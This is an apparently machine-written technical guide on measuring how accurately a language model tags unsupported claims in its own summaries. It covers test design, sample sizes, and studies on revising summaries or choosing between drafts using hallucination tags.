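No published score shows how accurately a model tags its own summaries, so anyone who wants to rely on self-tagging should measure its accuracy on their own documents. The test needs a second model, human labels and several hundred hallucinations. The results also help decide what to do with the tags, because a tagger good enough to guide a reader may be too inaccurate to edit a summary unsupervised.

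### Setting up the test

Call the model under test A and the comparison model B.

1. Choose sources like the ones that A will summarise in practice.
2. Have A and B summarise every source with the same prompt.
3. Have two people label the unsupported spans in all the summaries, without telling them which model wrote which. They should follow the same rules as the tagging prompt, for example on true additions.
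4. Have A tag both sets of summaries in fresh sessions, using three prompts: tags only, an explanation before the tags, and an explanation after them.
5. Have A tag its own summaries again in the conversations that produced them.
6. Have B tag both sets in fresh sessions, at least with the tags-only prompt.
7. Gather the tags that match no label and have people check them, without saying which condition they came from.

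The last step matters because annotators miss many hallucinations. It cannot catch errors that every person and both models missed, so measured recall will still be somewhat too high.

In the "before" prompt, the explanation should be complete before the list of tags begins, so that it can still prevent a false tag.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| A on its own summaries, A on B's | Authorship, mixed with any difference in how hard the errors are |
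| A's lead over B on A's summaries, A's lead over B on B's | Authorship |
| Explanation before the tags, tags only | The effect of the written reasoning and of the request for it |
| Explanation after the tags, tags only | The effect of the request alone |
| Gain from explaining on A's summaries, the same gain on B's | Whether explaining helps more with a model's own mistakes |
| Original conversation, fresh session | The effect of the earlier conversation |

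*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) warns that asking a model to reflect in the conversation where it made a mistake rarely works, but reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its mistake 90% of the time in one small test. A tester who can edit the conversation history could also replace A's answer with B's summary. If A misses as many of B's errors in that position as it does of its own, the problem is probably where the text appears rather than who wrote it.

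### Matching the two sets of summaries

The two sets should contain similar numbers of errors, because precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model tags 60% of unsupported sentences and 5% of supported ones. Its precision is 39% if one sentence in 20 is unsupported but 68% if three in 20 are, even though it is equally good at checking in both cases. Differences this large are realistic, as in RAGTruth, where Niu and colleagues counted 80 hallucinated spans in GPT-4's 943 news summaries and 828 in Mistral 7B's.

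The errors should also be about equally hard to find. GPT-4 was much better at finding unsupported numbers in patient summaries than at finding vaguer unsupported wording. If A's errors are mostly vague wording and B's are mostly wrong numbers, A will seem worse at finding its own errors than B's, even if authorship has no effect.

A tester can choose a model of similar ability as B, then select summaries so that both sets have similar numbers of each type of error. The tester should select whole summaries, because counting false tags requires the supported text around each error. Errors of the same type can still differ in how hard they are to find, so B also has to tag both sets.

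### How many hallucinations are enough

Suppose the tester wants to tell a recall of 60% from a recall of 70%. If each condition uses different spans, the number of unsupported spans needed per condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%, meaning that the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Here

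n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

so the test needs 353 spans in each condition, compared with 11 labels in the 2023 study.

Comparing two prompts usually takes fewer spans, because the model can tag the same ones with both. A span that is easy under both prompts, or hard under both, then cancels out, and only the spans on which the prompts disagree matter. If b is the share found only with one prompt, c the share found only with the other, and d the difference in recall, then

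n = 7.84 × (b + c − d²) / d²

Suppose the model finds 55% of the spans with both prompts, 15% only when it explains first and 5% only when it doesn't. The recalls are again 70% and 60%, but a paired test needs only 7.84 × 0.19 / 0.01, or about 149 spans. If the two prompts found spans independently, 46% of the spans would be found by only one prompt, and the test would again need 353. A paired test would need more than 353 spans only if the prompts tended to find different errors.

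The authorship comparison can't be fully paired because A's summaries and B's contain different errors, but both models tag each set, so their recall can be compared on the same errors. If each model's recall on its own errors is ten points lower than the other model's, the test needs about 75 to 180 spans per set, depending on how often the two models find the same ones. If only A has this gap, the test needs about four times as many.

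Collecting the hallucinated spans may be the hardest part. At the rates labelled in RAGTruth, finding 149 spans would take about 170 summaries by Mistral 7B but nearly 1,800 by GPT-4. Those labels are incomplete, so careful annotators would need fewer summaries, but a good current model may still make so few errors that a small team couldn't collect enough. Choosing difficult sources produces more errors, but precision measured on them will overstate precision on ordinary documents, where errors are rarer.

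These formulas also treat the spans as independent, although several errors in one summary may come from one misread sentence. It is safer to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents, with all their summaries and tags, to see how much the result varies. Running each prompt several times shows how much the tags change by chance, but adds no new hallucinations to the sample.

### What an untagged sentence is worth

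A tester who knows the recall and precision can calculate how useful the tags are to a reader. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summary sentences are unsupported, and the model tags whole sentences with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.4. It finds 30 of the 50. Those 30 are 40% of its tags, so it tags 75 sentences in all, 45 of them wrongly. Of the 925 untagged sentences, 20 are unsupported, or 2.2%, compared with 5% of all 1,000 sentences.

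The table keeps precision at 0.4 and varies the recall. The last column assumes that errors fall independently across sentences.

| Recall | Sentences tagged | Errors missed | Risk in an untagged sentence | Risk that an untagged ten-sentence summary contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 40 | 4.1% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 50 | 30 | 3.2% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 75 | 20 | 2.2% | 20% |
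| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 1.1% | 11% |

The absence of tags is therefore weak evidence that a summary has no errors. At a recall of 0.6, it lowers the risk of an error in a ten-sentence summary from 40% to 20%, but at a recall of 0.2 it barely changes the risk. A low error rate among untagged sentences can also mislead, because errors may have been rare to begin with. If 5% of all sentences contain errors, a tagger that never tagged anything would have an error rate of just 5% among its untagged sentences.

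The recall in this calculation must be measured on the model's own summaries. If a model often repeats, when tagging, the misreading that caused an error, recall measured on other models' text will make its empty lists look safer than they are.

### Choosing what to do with a tag

Whether the tags are good enough depends on how they are used, because the harm from false tags and missed errors differs from one use to another.

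| Action | If the tag is false | If the model misses a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tagged text | The summary loses a supported statement | The hallucination stays |
| Rewrite it | The rewrite may damage a correct statement | The hallucination usually stays |
| Show the tag to the reader | The reader checks one sentence needlessly | The reader may trust the sentence too much |
| Send tagged summaries to a person | The person reviews a sound summary | The summary may escape review |
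| Choose the draft with fewer tags | The program may reject the better draft | The program may accept the worse draft |

In the example with a recall of 0.6, automatic deletion would remove 30 unsupported sentences and 45 supported ones. That is worthwhile only if keeping an unsupported sentence does more than 1.5 times as much harm as deleting a supported one. This may be true of a wrong dose in a patient's instructions, but deletion is risky there too, because the 45 supported sentences could include a correct warning.

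Wrong tags do much less harm when the tags are just shown to a reader. The reader checks 75 sentences against the source to find 30 errors, or 2.5 sentences per error, compared with 20 when checking every sentence. Showing the tags is the best default when a person will read the summary anyway and has the source at hand.

Having a person review every tagged summary takes more work than the number of tags suggests. If the 1,000 sentences form 100 summaries of ten sentences each, about 54 summaries will have at least one tag. About nine of the other 46 will contain a hallucination that nobody reviews, compared with about 40 of the 100 if no summaries were checked.

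### Revising a summary from its tags

Automatic rewriting could in principle keep the good information that deletion loses. The experiments so far suggest that tags can help, but that the model needs a description of each problem as well as its location.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-REFINE*, tested this on three collections of summaries. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to tag unfaithful sentences, write a critique that identifies the error and suggests a correction, and rewrite the summary. An automatic checker called MiniCheck scored the results from 0 to 100:

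| Procedure | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o rewrites, no tags | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Claude tags, GPT-4o rewrites | 77.4 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o critiques and rewrites, no tags | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o tags, critiques and rewrites | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Both models share the work | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Rewriting without tags made the summaries in two of the three collections less faithful. Tags mostly prevented this but barely improved on the originals, while critiques raised the score on all three collections. An explanation can therefore help a model revise a summary even if it doesn't make the tags more accurate.

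GPT-4o did all three steps in one of the procedures, but the test summaries came from a range of systems, so it was not correcting its own work. The scores also come from another automatic checker, which may miss some of the same errors as the models.

An older test had a similar result. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo find and correct errors in meeting summaries by other models. The uncorrected summaries had an average rank of 6.75, where lower is better. The average was 5.44 when the reviser received only a brief note about each type of error, and 3.75 when it received the full step-by-step explanation. GPT-4 also did the ranking, though people checked a sample of its judgments.

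In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo was better at judging whether a summary contained a hallucination when it looked for one type of error per request. When a single request covered all nine types, it was correct 42.5% of the time, or 59.0% with step-by-step reasoning, both below the 62.0% it would have scored by answering "yes" every time. Using a separate request for each type raised its accuracy to 73.5% without reasoning and 72.0% with it.

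In a more recent experiment, clinicians counted the errors. Llama 3.1 8B summarised hospital stays for patients and then revised the summaries (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*). The two taggers were a prompted language model and MedCAT, a program that links medical terms to a database.

| Version | Contradictions | Unsupported statements | All errors |
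|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 8 | 21 | 29 |
| Revised without tags | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| Revised with MedCAT's tags | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Revised with the prompted model's tags | 5 | 17 | 22 |

Without tags, Llama corrected most of its contradictions but added new unsupported details. The number of unsupported medications rose from one to six. The revision prompt probably encouraged this, because it contained an instruction to add important information missing from the draft, including medications. A prompt for correcting hallucinations should not also contain instructions to add information.

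The prompted tagger gave the lowest count, but the evidence for it is weak. The clinicians' average ratings suggest there were only about 20 summaries per version. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 31 and 22 about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not name the model that ran the prompted tagger, so it may not have been tagging its own summaries.

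An error count can also favour summaries that contain less. GPT-5's summaries had 36 errors, more than Llama's first drafts, but clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries higher for relevance (4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.23). Anyone testing revision should therefore record the summaries' length and coverage as well as their errors.

The improvements were larger in *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026), but they are harder to attribute to tags. The system shortens the clinical notes, drafts a summary, flags weakly supported sentences and revises them. On a scale from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe), 23 raters gave the ordinary drafts between 3.74 and 4.13 on average and the revised summaries between 1.91 and 2.09. However, each rater saw only three cases, all with drafts known to contain hallucinations, and the ratings cover the whole system, not just the flagging.

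In the most direct test of self-revision, *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4.1 evaluate its own summaries and revise them using that feedback, on eight collections of texts. With no examples in the prompt, the revised summaries were closer to human-written ones than those from a plain prompt, but often less faithful to the source. The feedback covered general quality and did not tag unsupported spans, so asking the model specifically to look for those spans might work better.

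### Keeping the revision small

A reviser can remove an error and still spoil the summary. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) gives the example of a summary about the James Webb Space Telescope that had been altered to say that "biologists", not astronomers, were studying distant galaxies, and to call a "new" image "old". Correcting it required changing only those two words. A method with no worked examples in its prompt instead produced a paragraph about what the telescope is designed for, and explained that it is not for biological observations.

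A second method, which used six worked examples, made much smaller changes. In a comparison of ten summaries, 25 people rated its corrections 0.68 out of 1 on average, and the other method's 0.54. Both methods worked best when they had the original article. When they did, an automatic checker's average contradiction score was 18 or 19 out of 100, compared with 40 or more when GPT-4o mini relied on its own knowledge. A reviser should therefore always receive the source, even if the tags come with explanations.

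In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn against deleting a whole sentence to fix a small error, because the sentence may also contain a key fact. They also point out that wrong feedback can mislead a reviser, so they train theirs to check the feedback it receives. A prompt can do something similar. Seethakantha and colleagues instructed their reviser to keep any tagged text that turned out to be accurate. A program can keep changes small by accepting edits only in tagged sentences.

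A fair test of revision should compare summaries revised using the model's tags with both the first drafts and summaries revised without tags. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed earlier work on self-correction and found that many experiments started from needlessly weak answers. The instruction to stick to the source should therefore appear in the first prompt as well as the revision prompt. Otherwise, some of the improvement may come from that instruction. A revision using human labels would show how much more the summaries could improve with better tags. People should then label the revised summaries from scratch, because checking only the old errors would miss any new ones.

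### Choosing the cleaner of two drafts

Tags can also improve a summary without rewriting. The program generates two drafts, tags both and keeps the one with fewer tags. Because it doesn't edit either draft, this cannot add a new error, but an error in both drafts will remain.

Niu and colleagues tried this with a version of Llama 2 13B trained on their labels. They used 450 tasks, which included summaries, questions and business descriptions. For each task, the trained model compared responses by two models with similar hallucination rates.

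| Pair of models | Random choice | Fewer tagged spans | Only responses with no tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 52.4% | 41.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% |

Each percentage is the share of chosen responses that contained a hallucination. The strictest rule did best, but for the weaker pair it left 122 of the 450 tasks without an acceptable response. Those were probably the harder tasks, so part of the fall to 19.3% comes from leaving them out. A real system would have to generate more drafts for those tasks or send them to a person.

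Choosing among several outputs usually achieves only part of the possible improvement. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained detector chose among ten solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 31.8% of problems, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote, but at least one of the ten solutions was correct for 56.4% of problems.

Prompted models have had mixed results at selecting faithful summaries. Wan and colleagues asked models to pick the one faithful summary out of three. On MeetingBank, GPT-4o chose correctly 62.5% of the time and Claude 78.1%, compared with 33% for guessing. But when Yuan and Zhang had a model score several of GPT-4.1's drafts for faithfulness, coverage and fluency together, the selected drafts were often less faithful than a summary from a plain prompt. To get the most faithful draft, a program should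 therefore select on faithfulness alone.

Drafts by two different models are also less likely to share a misreading than two drafts by the same model. But if A tags both drafts, it may overlook more errors in its own and choose that one too often. The test described above would reveal this bias. If the bias is large, a third model could do the tagging.

The human labels from the test can also help a model judge later summaries of the same articles. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a model judged a new summary more accurately when its prompt included other summaries of the same article with human labels. This works only for sources that already have labeled summaries, so it suits repeated tests of new models or prompts on a fixed set of documents. A tester should still have people label a sample of each new model's summaries, since the model may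 make errors missing from the old examples.
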